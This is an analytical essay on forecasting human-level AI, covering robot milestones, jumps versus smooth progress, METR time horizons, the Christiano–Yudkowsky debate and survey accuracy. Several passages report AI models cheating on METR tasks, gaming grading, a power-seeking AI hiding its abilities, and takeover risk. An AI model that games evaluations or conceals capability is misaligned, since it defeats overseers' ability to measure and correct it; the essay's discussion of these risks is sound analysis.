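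GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. But across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models ended with a total of only five dishes in the rack, and no model ended with any laundry in the washing machine. A score recorded after practice also does not show how much the practice helped.

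| Condition | Late 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from experience | Partly met | Practice greatly reduces failures, but robots practice a few set tasks, often with people judging the attempts |
| Complexity | Partly met | Robots finish chores that take several minutes, but had not cooked simple meals or cleaned a whole kitchen when Rivière and Denain reviewed them in February |
| Lack of structure | Met for a few chores | Robots tidy, fold laundry and make beds in homes they have never seen |
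| All three at once, in a real place | Unmet | Robots mostly do their learning before they arrive |

The third verdict is the most generous. Rivière and Denain suggest that a robot may handle a new room more easily than familiar things in an unexpected state, such as a nearly full dishwasher or a plate with dried food on it. A test of three chores in 30 homes includes few such states.

### Whether human-level AI needs a body

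The definition of HLMI and Nils Nilsson's employment test both include physical work, so a machine that cannot load a dishwasher does not meet the definition of HLMI, whatever else it can do.

Another argument does not depend on definitions. Moravec thought that human reasoning works only because it rests on much older knowledge of the physical world. If so, a machine that learned mainly from text might reason badly wherever people had not written down what everyone knows from handling things. A 2025 result fits this argument. When Black and colleagues had GPT-4 choose a robot's next small job, it did worse than every other planner they tried, even though it only had to pick a phrase and another model handled the movements. But GPT-4 was already an old model, and a newer one might do much better.

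On the other hand, someone who is paralyzed can be an excellent lawyer or physicist, so intellectual work does not require the ability to move objects. It may still require having perceived and acted in the world at some point. Progress in mathematics is better evidence about machines. AI systems now do research-level mathematics, while the best ones cannot reliably put a simulated dish in a rack. In mathematics, at least, machines did not need physical skill before they could do advanced reasoning. If AI took over AI research, it could also work on robots, so physical competence might follow human-level AI instead of leading to it.

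If human-level AI means AI that can do most intellectual work, the second case is stronger. But the learning in Rohrer's milestone matters whether or not the system has a body. A system that got better at a job by doing it would be more useful in an office or a kitchen, and researchers could test for that ability without a robot.

### What happens to the 20 years

Rohrer's estimate makes most sense if he expected robots to learn in the real world first and the rest of human thought to take another two decades. But machines advanced first in language, programming and mathematics.

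The models behind Physical Intelligence's robots started out as systems trained on images and text. When Black and colleagues removed web data from the training, the robot became significantly worse at following instructions about kinds of objects it had not handled before. Robot learning is therefore partly a result of the progress that Rohrer might have expected it to signal in advance. Someone who already knows how good language models are learns less from a capable robot than Rohrer would have in 2011.

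Rohrer gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2052. With a 20-year lead, the robot would arrive in about 2032. If a robot met all three conditions in 2027, the same lead would put human-level AI in 2047. But those 20 years would include time to develop abilities that machines already had.

If human-level AI includes physical work, the wait after the milestone is mainly the time robots need to go from learning a few jobs to doing most of them. That could take much less than 20 years, or longer if hands and batteries improve slowly. If human-level AI covers only intellectual work, it could arrive before the robot does, in which case the milestone would come too late to serve as a warning. For the same reason, a robot's failure with the laundry is no evidence that human-level AI in this narrower sense is more than 20 years away.

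## Whether AI ability rises smoothly or in jumps

Anyone watching the language models in Artificial Analysis's simulated kitchen would have concluded that they could not load a dishwasher. A model only slightly better at each movement might load it most of the time. Two people can therefore watch the same progress and disagree about whether it was a jump.

### Fifty steps in a row

Suppose a task has 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and a mistake on one does not affect the others. A machine that gets each step right with probability p finishes the task with probability p⁵⁰.

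| Success on each step | Average number of steps right | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 8% |
| 98% | 49 | 36% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 61% |

From the top row to the bottom, the success rate per step improves by 10%, while the share of finished tasks rises more than a hundredfold. Both measures are valid, though they suit different people. A customer cares about finished tasks, but a forecaster should follow the success rate per step, because it improves visibly while the share of finished tasks is still close to zero.

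A machine can finish more tasks if it can detect when a step has gone wrong and try again. With up to three attempts at each step, a machine that succeeds 90% of the time per attempt gets 99.9% of steps right (1 − 0.1³) and finishes about 95% of the tasks. A reliable way to check work can therefore produce a jump even when the machine's skill at each attempt stays the same.

### The last missing skill

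A job can also become automatable all at once because it needs several skills and machines lack only one of them. An AI that can read invoices, keep accounts and write to customers may replace nobody if it cannot remember last month's dealings. Once it has a memory, it can do the whole job, even if memory was no harder to build than the other skills. The jump is large if machines lack the same skill for most jobs, but if the missing skill differs from job to job, automation spreads out over years.

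*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a real case from aviation. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, which the fastest ocean liners averaged in about 1909. If the aircraft could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But early aircraft could not fly the roughly 1,600 miles, so for years they got faster without affecting the record for the crossing. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across nonstop in 1919, they went about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

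The pattern recurred with missiles in 1957. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can reach another continent only if its engines first push it far faster than any aircraft of the time. The first successful test cut the shortest time for sending a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace thought someone who followed rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted this jump. That is encouraging for Kruel's question, but rocket engineers knew exactly what speed they needed, whereas nobody knows how good an AI's memory has to be before it can keep a job.

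### Jumps in the history of technology

Both cases come from AI Impacts' search for discontinuities, which are jumps well above what the past trend predicted. The researchers took 38 measures of technological progress, extended each past trend as a straight line or an exponential curve, and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate each new record equaled. Ten events clearly equaled more than a century of progress each, and five equaled between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the best guess, but the trends before them were too unclear to make that remarkable.

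Nuclear weapons, which Narayanan and Kapoor use as their example of an unmistakable milestone, are on the list of ten. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. But they were not clearly a cheaper way to get the same explosive effect, so they may have been a jump in strength without being one in cost.

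The choice of curve can matter as much as the choice of measure, because a forecaster who fits a straight line to an accelerating trend will keep finding jumps. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, which put it about 400 years ahead of the trend. But warships had been growing along a curve steeper than an exponential, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

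About a third of the trends had at least one large, clear jump, and such jumps accounted for 14% of all progress. These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose many trends that people already suspected of jumping. Even so, large, clear jumps occurred at an average rate of only 0.1% per trend per year, or about 0.5% over any five years.

The search provides little direct evidence about AI. Progress in computer chess was so smooth that a result four years ahead of the trend stood out, and AlexNet, a celebrated image-recognition program, was only a few years ahead of a short trend. Neither advance counts as a substantial discontinuity, but two trends are too few to show that AI progress is unusually smooth.

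Fifteen of the trends changed speed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change of speed coincided with a jump. Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds up, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, even when the jump itself achieves little.

### Abilities that appear suddenly in larger models

Language models allow a more direct test, because developers can train the same kind of model in many sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Performance stays close to random guessing until models reach some threshold size, then rises well above chance. Someone who had seen only the smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

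*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) gives an example of a jump on one benchmark. A model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got 1% of answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The rise looks sudden partly because of the sizes tested. The largest model was more than 13 times as big as the middle one, which was only about twice as big as the smallest. Models with between 13 and 175 billion parameters might have shown a more gradual rise.

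Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many emergent abilities are products of the scoring rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their evidence: scores jump when an answer counts only if it matches exactly, but the probability that the model gives to each correct piece of text rises smoothly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) expresses the general point in symbols. A pass-or-fail benchmark reports

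A = P(Z > τ)

where Z is the model's underlying score and τ is the pass mark. If Z drifts slowly upward, A can stay near zero for a long time and then shoot up as Z crosses τ. The 50-step task works in the same way.

If this explanation is right, measuring the underlying score should make abilities easier to forecast, and for some benchmarks it does. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a large experiment with 25 collections of training text. Using smooth scores of this kind, the researchers found that results on five well-known benchmarks were more than 80% predictable from models trained with 0.01% of the computing power.

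Averages can also hide progress. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted benchmark questions by difficulty. As models grew, their performance on hard questions first fell and then rose, while their performance on easy questions rose, fell and then rose again. The two trends offset each other at first, so the overall score stayed flat until performance on the easy questions began to rise again. Wu and Lo used the separate curves to predict where the overall score would start to rise sharply.

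Scoring rules and averages do not explain every apparent jump. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that some abrupt changes also appear in smooth measures and inside the models during a single training run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports one such change, in which several smooth measures, including word length and vocabulary, shifted at the same point in training. This is good evidence that a model can reorganize abruptly, but the change occurred in small models and concerned how they form words, which is far more limited than suddenly gaining the ability to do a job.

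### The length of tasks

METR's time horizon avoids some of these problems because it does not depend on a single pass mark. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits a curve for each AI relating its chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR estimated it at about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

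METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares how long the time horizon took to double on the original set of tasks and on a larger, revised set:

| Models released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The oldest models in the revised series keep their original estimates, which helps to explain why the top row is the same. In both columns, recent progress is faster than the long-run average. The new tasks made the trend since 2023 steeper because they raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. So the trend depends partly on which tasks METR includes.

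The time horizon reached about 4.9 hours with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 12 hours with Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached 17.4 hours in April. The blog post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, and Opus 4.6 had already reached half that.

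The estimate rose from 4.9 to 12 hours in under three months, but the uncertainty is wide enough that the true change could be a large jump, a small one or none. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 2.7 to 10.4 hours for the earlier model and from 5.3 to 60.6 hours for the later one.

The measurements then became less reliable. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol also depended on how it treated cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of the three robust. If the time horizon had kept doubling every 129 days, METR's latest figure for the trend since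 2023, it would have reached about 64 hours by early December, but METR's tasks are too short to confirm that.

METR's data also show that the 50-step example is too simple. The length of task an AI completes 80% of the time is between a tenth and a quarter of its 50% time horizon. It would be about a third (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32) if the AI had the same small chance of a fatal slip in every minute of work. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR makes six attempts at each task, and an AI with an even chance each time would fail all six less than 2% of the time. Random slips therefore cannot explain all the failures. Some tasks probably need something that GPT-5 lacked altogether, as expected from the argument about the last missing skill.

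In 2023, two years before METR's paper, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed grading AGI by task length. He called a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A system could then be a one-minute AGI long before it was a one-month AGI, so nobody would have to choose a single moment when AGI arrived.

METR's figures cover mainly software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they are not grades on Ngo's scale. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Even within software companies, the time horizon depends on the task. In October, OpenAI's agents had a time horizon of only two to four hours on the company's own research. Length is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. A person might take a month to summarize an enormous book or to invent a new kind of sensor, but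 only the summary is mostly reading.

### A change of slope

Epoch AI's capabilities index combines more than fifty benchmarks into one score, so that it keeps rising after models have mastered any single test. Its method resembles one that Epoch AI used for a separate index of mathematical ability. There, the chance that a model gets a question right is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a equal to 1, the chance rises from about 5% to 95% as ability goes from three points below the difficulty to three points above it. A steady rise in θ therefore produces a burst of progress on one question after another.

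The best score on the general index rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, according to Globaia, a site that charts AI progress. That averages about 14 points a year. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds new results and, according to its *Our latest work*, changed its statistical method in November, so small differences between old and new charts mean little.

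The average does not show that progress changed speed. In its April study of acceleration, Epoch AI compared how well eight possible curves predicted results that were not used to fit them. For the general index, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The reasoning models had a single jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Grace had noticed the same combination of a discontinuity and a change of speed in other technologies.

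The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on performance under those limits. Epoch also noted that the three measures that did accelerate mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The jump may therefore be much smaller in work that needs a human judge.

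METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress roughly doubled after October 2025, from about 15 to 29 points a year. According to Globaia, two explanations fit the data. Anthropic may have moved once to a faster pace that it will keep, in which case 2027 would bring about two years' worth of progress at the earlier pace. Or each gain may speed up the next, in which case 2027 might bring four to five years' worth, based on one model.

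### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in 2021 which of these patterns to expect near the end. Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Output was then doubling about every 25 years, or growing about 3% a year, and doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. If Christiano was right, the world would have several very strange years as a warning. But he also gave a fast takeoff, with little warning, a probability of about one third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

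Christiano's main reason for expecting smooth progress was that anyone who can build something impressive could usually have built a slightly worse but still useful version a little earlier. Companies competing to make useful AI look for such versions, which leaves little room for sudden jumps. Yudkowsky gave AlphaGo as an example of a jump, and Christiano replied that too few people had been working on Go to produce the intermediate versions.

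Yudkowsky relied on a comparison with evolution. The number of brain cells roughly quadrupled from monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first change made little difference to the world, while the second led to language, mathematics and nuclear weapons. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it could leave large improvements unused for millions of years, whereas a profit-seeking company would not. This reply considerably weakens the comparison, though Christiano admitted that the case was awkward for him.

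Yudkowsky also doubted that economic output would give a warning. He thought regulators might keep self-driving cars off the roads until after a much more dangerous AI existed, and a power-seeking AI might hide its ability until it could use it. Even if ability grew smoothly in a laboratory, people outside would then see no sign of it before a catastrophe.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply about AI that improves AI. Christiano expected AI that is mediocre at this to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky accepted the order but thought the gap might be a month, or even an hour. He compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a tiny difference in how many neutrons each neutron produces has enormous effects. If each neutron produces an average of 1.001 neutrons, one neutron becomes about 22,000 after 10,000 generations, but if the average is 0.999, almost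 none are left.

Astral Codex Ten found the comparison confusing, since nothing in AI corresponds to the loss of neutrons. But the feedback loop in AI research has a threshold. If each improvement doubles research output, progress speeds up when the next improvement takes less than twice as much work as the last, and slows down when it takes more. At 1.9 or 2.1 times as much work, each wait is only 5% shorter or longer than the one before. A small change in the difficulty of research could therefore eventually change the pace of progress sharply, but the change would take many rounds to become obvious, so observers would have more time than Yudkowsky's hour.

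The evidence since 2021 favors Christiano's view of the years before any jump. The two men had discussed a world with hundreds of billions of dollars invested in AI, and investment has now reached that level. The lead on Epoch's index has passed from one company to another 12 times since March 2023, which fits Christiano's argument about competition. There have also been many months in which AI could help with research but not do it alone.

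None of this refutes Yudkowsky, because he too expects steady trends until the break. He thought smooth trends were irrelevant unless someone knew where on them the important abilities would appear. The writer Gwern made the same complaint about a standard measure of how well models predict text, since nobody could tell beforehand from the scores that a model would be useful at 0.80 but a toy at 0.95. Christiano replied that he was willing to predict jobs, revenue or any benchmark Yudkowsky cared to name. This was a fair challenge, but the two found it hard to agree on a test apart from a bet on the Mathematical Olympiad.

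Christiano believes progress will be gradual, but he is still concerned about its pace. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. World output has not yet come close to doubling in four years, so the warning is hard to reconcile with his forecast about output. They can both be right only if growth rises very steeply soon, or if a takeover comes before AI has transformed the economy, which would be much like the scenario Yudkowsky described.

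### Three theorems

In the autumn of 2026, AI produced three mathematical results with exact dates. On September 8 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems named in 2000. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. On October 6 the company released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, no fast algorithm can do even slightly better than the standard approximations unless P equals NP. On October 18 its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. That result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which human mathematicians had settled in three dimensions only the year before.

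By AI Impacts' method, the first of these could count as a jump. People had solved one Millennium problem in 26 years, so a second solution equals 26 years of progress at the old rate. But one earlier event can't establish a trend, and a count of famous problems is a very coarse measure. A proof with one faulty step doesn't count, just as one mistake fails the 50-step task.

Automated proof checking probably also made the rise more sudden. A program such as Lean can reject a faulty step in a proof, so an AI can try again until the step is right.

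Earlier trends showed that mathematical ability was rising fast. Epoch AI's mathematics index had been accelerating since reasoning models appeared. The best score on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems, rose from under 2% to 52% by November, according to Globaia. A general index was a less reliable guide. Epoch found in May that Claude models had usually been weaker at mathematics than their overall scores suggested, although the gap seemed to be narrowing. Someone who followed these figures in August could reasonably have expected AI to solve important open problems soon.

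Someone following the trends could not have predicted from them which problems AI would solve, or when. The trends measure how a model does in an ordinary test, whereas OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, according to Live Science. That is about a hundred years of work for a single agent, and OpenAI had to decide to use that much computing. Success may also have depended on a human idea. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, though OpenAI denies having seen that work. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that its proof introduces a completely new construction, and benchmark scores can't be used to predict when someone will think of one.

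Under Epoch's formula, a forecaster needs both a model's ability, θ, and a problem's difficulty, b, to predict when a model will solve the problem. Researchers estimate b from the results of models that have tried the problem, and if every model has failed, they can tell only that b is high. This was true of all three theorems until AI proved them. Forecasts of human-level AI have a similar gap, because anyone can follow the rise of θ on a chart, but nobody knows the value at which a machine could do most human work.

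## How much a milestone tells us about timing

When AI reaches a milestone, forecasters have to decide how much to change their predicted dates. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the size of the change, but it requires a number that nobody has for human-level AI.

### The missing number

Take a forecaster who gives human-level AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years. To use the rule, this person also needs two rates. The hit rate, h, is the chance that AI would have reached the milestone by now if human-level AI really is that near. The false-alarm rate, f, is the chance that AI would have reached it by now even though human-level AI is further off. The new estimate is

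P = 0.2h / (0.2h + 0.8f)

With a hit rate of 90%, the results are as follows:

| False-alarm rate | Estimate if AI has reached the milestone | Estimate if it has not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 43% | 3% |
| 5% | 82% | 3% |

Once the milestone is reached, the false-alarm rate therefore determines whether a forecaster still thinks human-level AI is probably more than five years away or is fairly sure it will arrive within five years. The false-alarm rate matters much less while the milestone is out of reach, because the estimate falls to about 3% in both of the lower rows. That result depends on the hit rate. Hayes and Ford argued that a machine could do most human jobs and still fail a Turing test, or in other words, that the test has a low hit rate. If the hit rate were 30% instead of 90%, the estimate in the last row would fall only to 16%, so a failure would be weak evidence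 that human-level AI is more than five years away.

The developer of a medical test can measure both rates by trying the test on people with the disease and people without it. Human-level AI has no past cases, so nobody can measure the hit rate. The false-alarm rate does have past cases to draw on, because for decades human-level AI was more than five years away, but AI reaches each milestone only once, and one event is not enough to estimate a rate. Yudkowsky made the same complaint when he wished for statistics from a thousand Earths.

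The record is also misleading about milestones that AI has not reached. None of them has produced a false alarm, but that is true even of the irrelevant ones. In 2023 no program had yet beaten the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds*, but hardly anyone would have taken a win as a sign of human-level AI. It is also too early to judge milestones that AI reached recently. Language models first passed a five-minute Turing test in 2025, so under Kruel's five-year rule that can't count as a false alarm until 2030.

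### A program not designed for chess

Enough time has passed for one older milestone to fail as a sign that human-level AI is near. In 2011 a reader of Kruel's interviews answered the same questions in a comment, and named as a milestone a program that beats a human chess master although nobody designed it specifically for chess. The reader gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2150, assuming that it needs roughly three to seven more innovations as fundamental as information theory and that one occurs about every 25 years. If the chess program was supposed to appear within five years of human-level AI, it should also have been more than a century away.

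The best candidate for the first system to meet the description is AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017. It used one method to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games to study. In 100 games against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, it won 28 and lost none, so it would clearly have beaten a human master. Five years later, less than a week after ChatGPT's release, there was still no human-level AI.

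A strict reader could object to AlphaZero because DeepMind designed it for board games and trained a separate copy for each one. Its successor MuZero, announced in November 2019, learned chess without using the rules to plan its moves, and learned dozens of Atari video games with the same method. The five years after MuZero's announcement ended in November 2024. Almost a year later, the best AI agent could complete only 2.5% of a set of paid freelance projects.

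The strictest reading requires a program built for some other purpose, such as a language model, to play master-level chess as a by-product. In 2023 one of OpenAI's language models played about as well as a good club player, which is below master level, so on this reading the five years cannot end before 2028. The rule has failed on the other two readings and remains open on this one, but anyone who adopts this reading only now is reinterpreting the rule to keep it from failing.

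The same reader said that software able to invent pictures of Manhattan streets realistic enough to fool people would be a huge milestone, but one that seemed "impossibly distant". Image generators could do this about a decade later. So the reader overestimated the wait for both achievements, and also how much would follow from the chess program.

Early AI researchers had put similar trust in chess. According to a history of the field quoted by Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, they believed that anyone who got to the essence of great chess playing would have reached the core of human thought. But some brilliant chess players are unexceptional at everything else, which the researchers could have noticed at the time. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. It took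 40 years, and human-level AI did not arrive in the five years after Deep Blue's victory.

### How well researchers predict milestones

Researchers' forecasts of milestones are worth checking because they are the only part of their AI forecasts that anyone can score so far. If researchers can't predict when AI will write a good school essay, there is less reason to trust their forecasts of human-level machine intelligence.

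In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked about 32 milestones, and respondents expected AI to reach 20 of them within ten years. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded the median forecasts in 2023. Six milestones had come sooner than expected, and six had come later or were overdue. Only one miss fell outside respondents' 90% confidence range. They had been 90% confident that AI would win at *Angry Birds* by then, and it had not.

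Levermore (2023) scored the same forecasts and counted 10 milestones reached, when the respondents' probabilities implied about 9. Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average of

(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The respondents scored 0.21. They would have done worse if every wait they predicted had been 1.5 times as long (0.27) or 1.5 times as short (0.29), so their sense of the overall pace was about right. But 0.21 is not much better than 0.25. Levermore's method of rounding probabilities down made their score somewhat worse than it should have been.

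It was also hard to tell which milestones AI had reached. Levermore's 90% confidence interval for the number reached ran from 7 to 15. Alexander thought AI had written a good enough high school history essay by 2023, while Levermore thought it had not.

Researchers' forecasts were much worse when Grace repeated the survey in 2022. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came sooner than the new respondents expected and none came later. Hardly any of the forecast dates had passed when he graded them, so a milestone that had arrived by then was almost bound to be early. Stronger evidence of error is that respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did.

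Three of those nine had happened before the survey. For example, a program called Pluribus beat top professionals at poker in 2019, but in 2022 the median respondent expected a poker program of that standard in 2027. Five more arrived with ChatGPT, about three months after the survey closed. Respondents had expected each of them to take four to ten years.

Alexander suspected that respondents were giving a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, regardless of when they were asked. If they always said "six years", their forecast dates would have been six years later in 2022 than in 2016. If they had a fixed date in mind, the dates would not have moved. The typical date moved later by three years, halfway between the two.

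The five milestones that came with ChatGPT count as one surprise, because a single system reached them all. They should also count as one piece of evidence about timing. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that human-level AI is near at 20%, then sees three milestones reached, each three times as likely if human-level AI is near as if it is not. If the milestones are independent, the estimate should rise to 87%. If one advance produced all three, it should rise only to 43%, as it would after a single milestone.

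The largest survey so far, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), collected answers from 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023. The researchers gave most of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Their longest forecast, 27 years, was for solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's models solved one less than three years after the survey.

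That miss matters for timing because respondents expected a Millennium-type solution in about 2050, three years after their date for HLMI. Someone who trusted that order would have concluded in September 2026 that machines could probably do every human task already, even though AI agents were still failing at most freelance projects. Different random groups answered the two questions, and a gap of three years is small for forecasts this uncertain. Still, nothing in the answers suggested that AI would solve such a problem long before it could do ordinary work.

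### The latest panels

In mid-2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on difficult AI benchmarks. They expected too little progress, and according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), AI experts expected even less.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports the panel's predictions for a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one recent batch of the problems, about five years ahead of the median expert's forecast. That is a large error for a five-year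 forecast, though the problems change over time and later batches could be harder.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon at a stricter standard, 80% success instead of 50%. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts, superforecasters and the public all expected the figure to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to between three and four hours by the end of 2026, eight months later. They differed by nine years on when it would reach eight hours, which is only a little more than another doubling. The median expert gave even odds that AI would manage eight-hour software tasks at that standard by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037.

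Some forecasters have done better. At the start of 2025, the AI Futures Project invited people to predict how AI would develop that year. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The forecasters were volunteers with an unusual interest in the subject, and their median date for human-level AI was 2030. Their accuracy on benchmarks may not extend to that date.

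Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 AI progress about as well as those who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. A good record of predicting one year's benchmarks is therefore no reason to prefer an early date for human-level AI to a late one.

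### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In their 2021 debate, Christiano and Yudkowsky managed to agree on one test, which was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the probability at about 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

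Yudkowsky's forecast was closer, but both men had thought the event unlikely. He had given it twice the probability, so someone who had considered the two equally good guides should now favor him by two to one. That is a modest change, and it concerns their judgment about AI and mathematics. The result is much weaker evidence on the question that divided them, whether AI will improve abruptly once it can improve itself.

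In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, whether an AI that could win a gold medal would "just be AGI". Sanderson thought the medal would be one more benchmark. Patel returned to the question three years later, in *Grant Sanderson*, and called that answer wise and correct.

The date of a milestone can depend on luck that has nothing to do with how close human-level AI is. By 2024 an AI could solve a Math Olympiad geometry problem in 19 seconds, largely by brute force, but it struggled with combinatorics, where the problems are more like puzzles. That year's exam had two combinatorics problems. Sanderson thought AI would have won gold a year earlier than it did if one of them had been about geometry instead.

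He also thought that nobody could say what solving a famous problem would show without knowing what the solution looked like. A model trained on every field might solve one by finding a connection between two of them. Few mathematicians can do that, but the ability would be little help in a job like video editing. Other problems, like Fermat's Last Theorem, can't be solved until someone develops a large body of new theory. A machine that could do that would have an ability that today's models have barely shown.

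Forecasters can therefore improve on a guess about the false-alarm rate by waiting until AI reaches the milestone and then looking at how it did so. Deep Blue's methods were so narrow that its victory should have changed forecasts less than people would have thought beforehand.

### Dates for human-level AI

If researchers based their dates for HLMI on when they expected the milestones, earlier milestone dates would come with earlier HLMI dates. The surveys show little sign of this.

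| Survey | Even odds of HLMI by | Change in milestone dates |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | |
| 2019 | 2060 | 13 of 18 earlier than in 2016 |
| 2022 | 2060 | Typically 3 years later than in 2016 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 1 year earlier than in 2022, on average |

The 2019 figures come from *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which used an easier definition of HLMI, covering more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Its respondents brought the date for a best-selling novel by an AI forward from 2059 to 2034, but their date for HLMI was almost the same as in 2016. Zhang and colleagues also surveyed the 2016 respondents again. The 49 whose answers they could match had moved their date for HLMI from 2062 to 2076, though a change of that size could be chance in such a small group.

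Between 2022 and 2023, respondents' forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, while their dates for the milestones moved one year earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had appeared in the meantime. Respondents may have reacted to a general impression that AI was moving fast, without reconsidering each task.

The wording of the question affected the forecasts more than the events of that year did. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. With the first wording, the forecast was even odds in 17 years, and with the second it was even odds in 34. An average of the two doesn't show how unsettled most respondents' views were.

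Kruel's respondents expected human-level AI sooner. According to AI Impacts, 20 of them gave full answers, with median dates of 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%. Many of them worked on AGI, and people who choose that work probably tend to think it can succeed soon. Kruel's definition was also easier to meet than HLMI.

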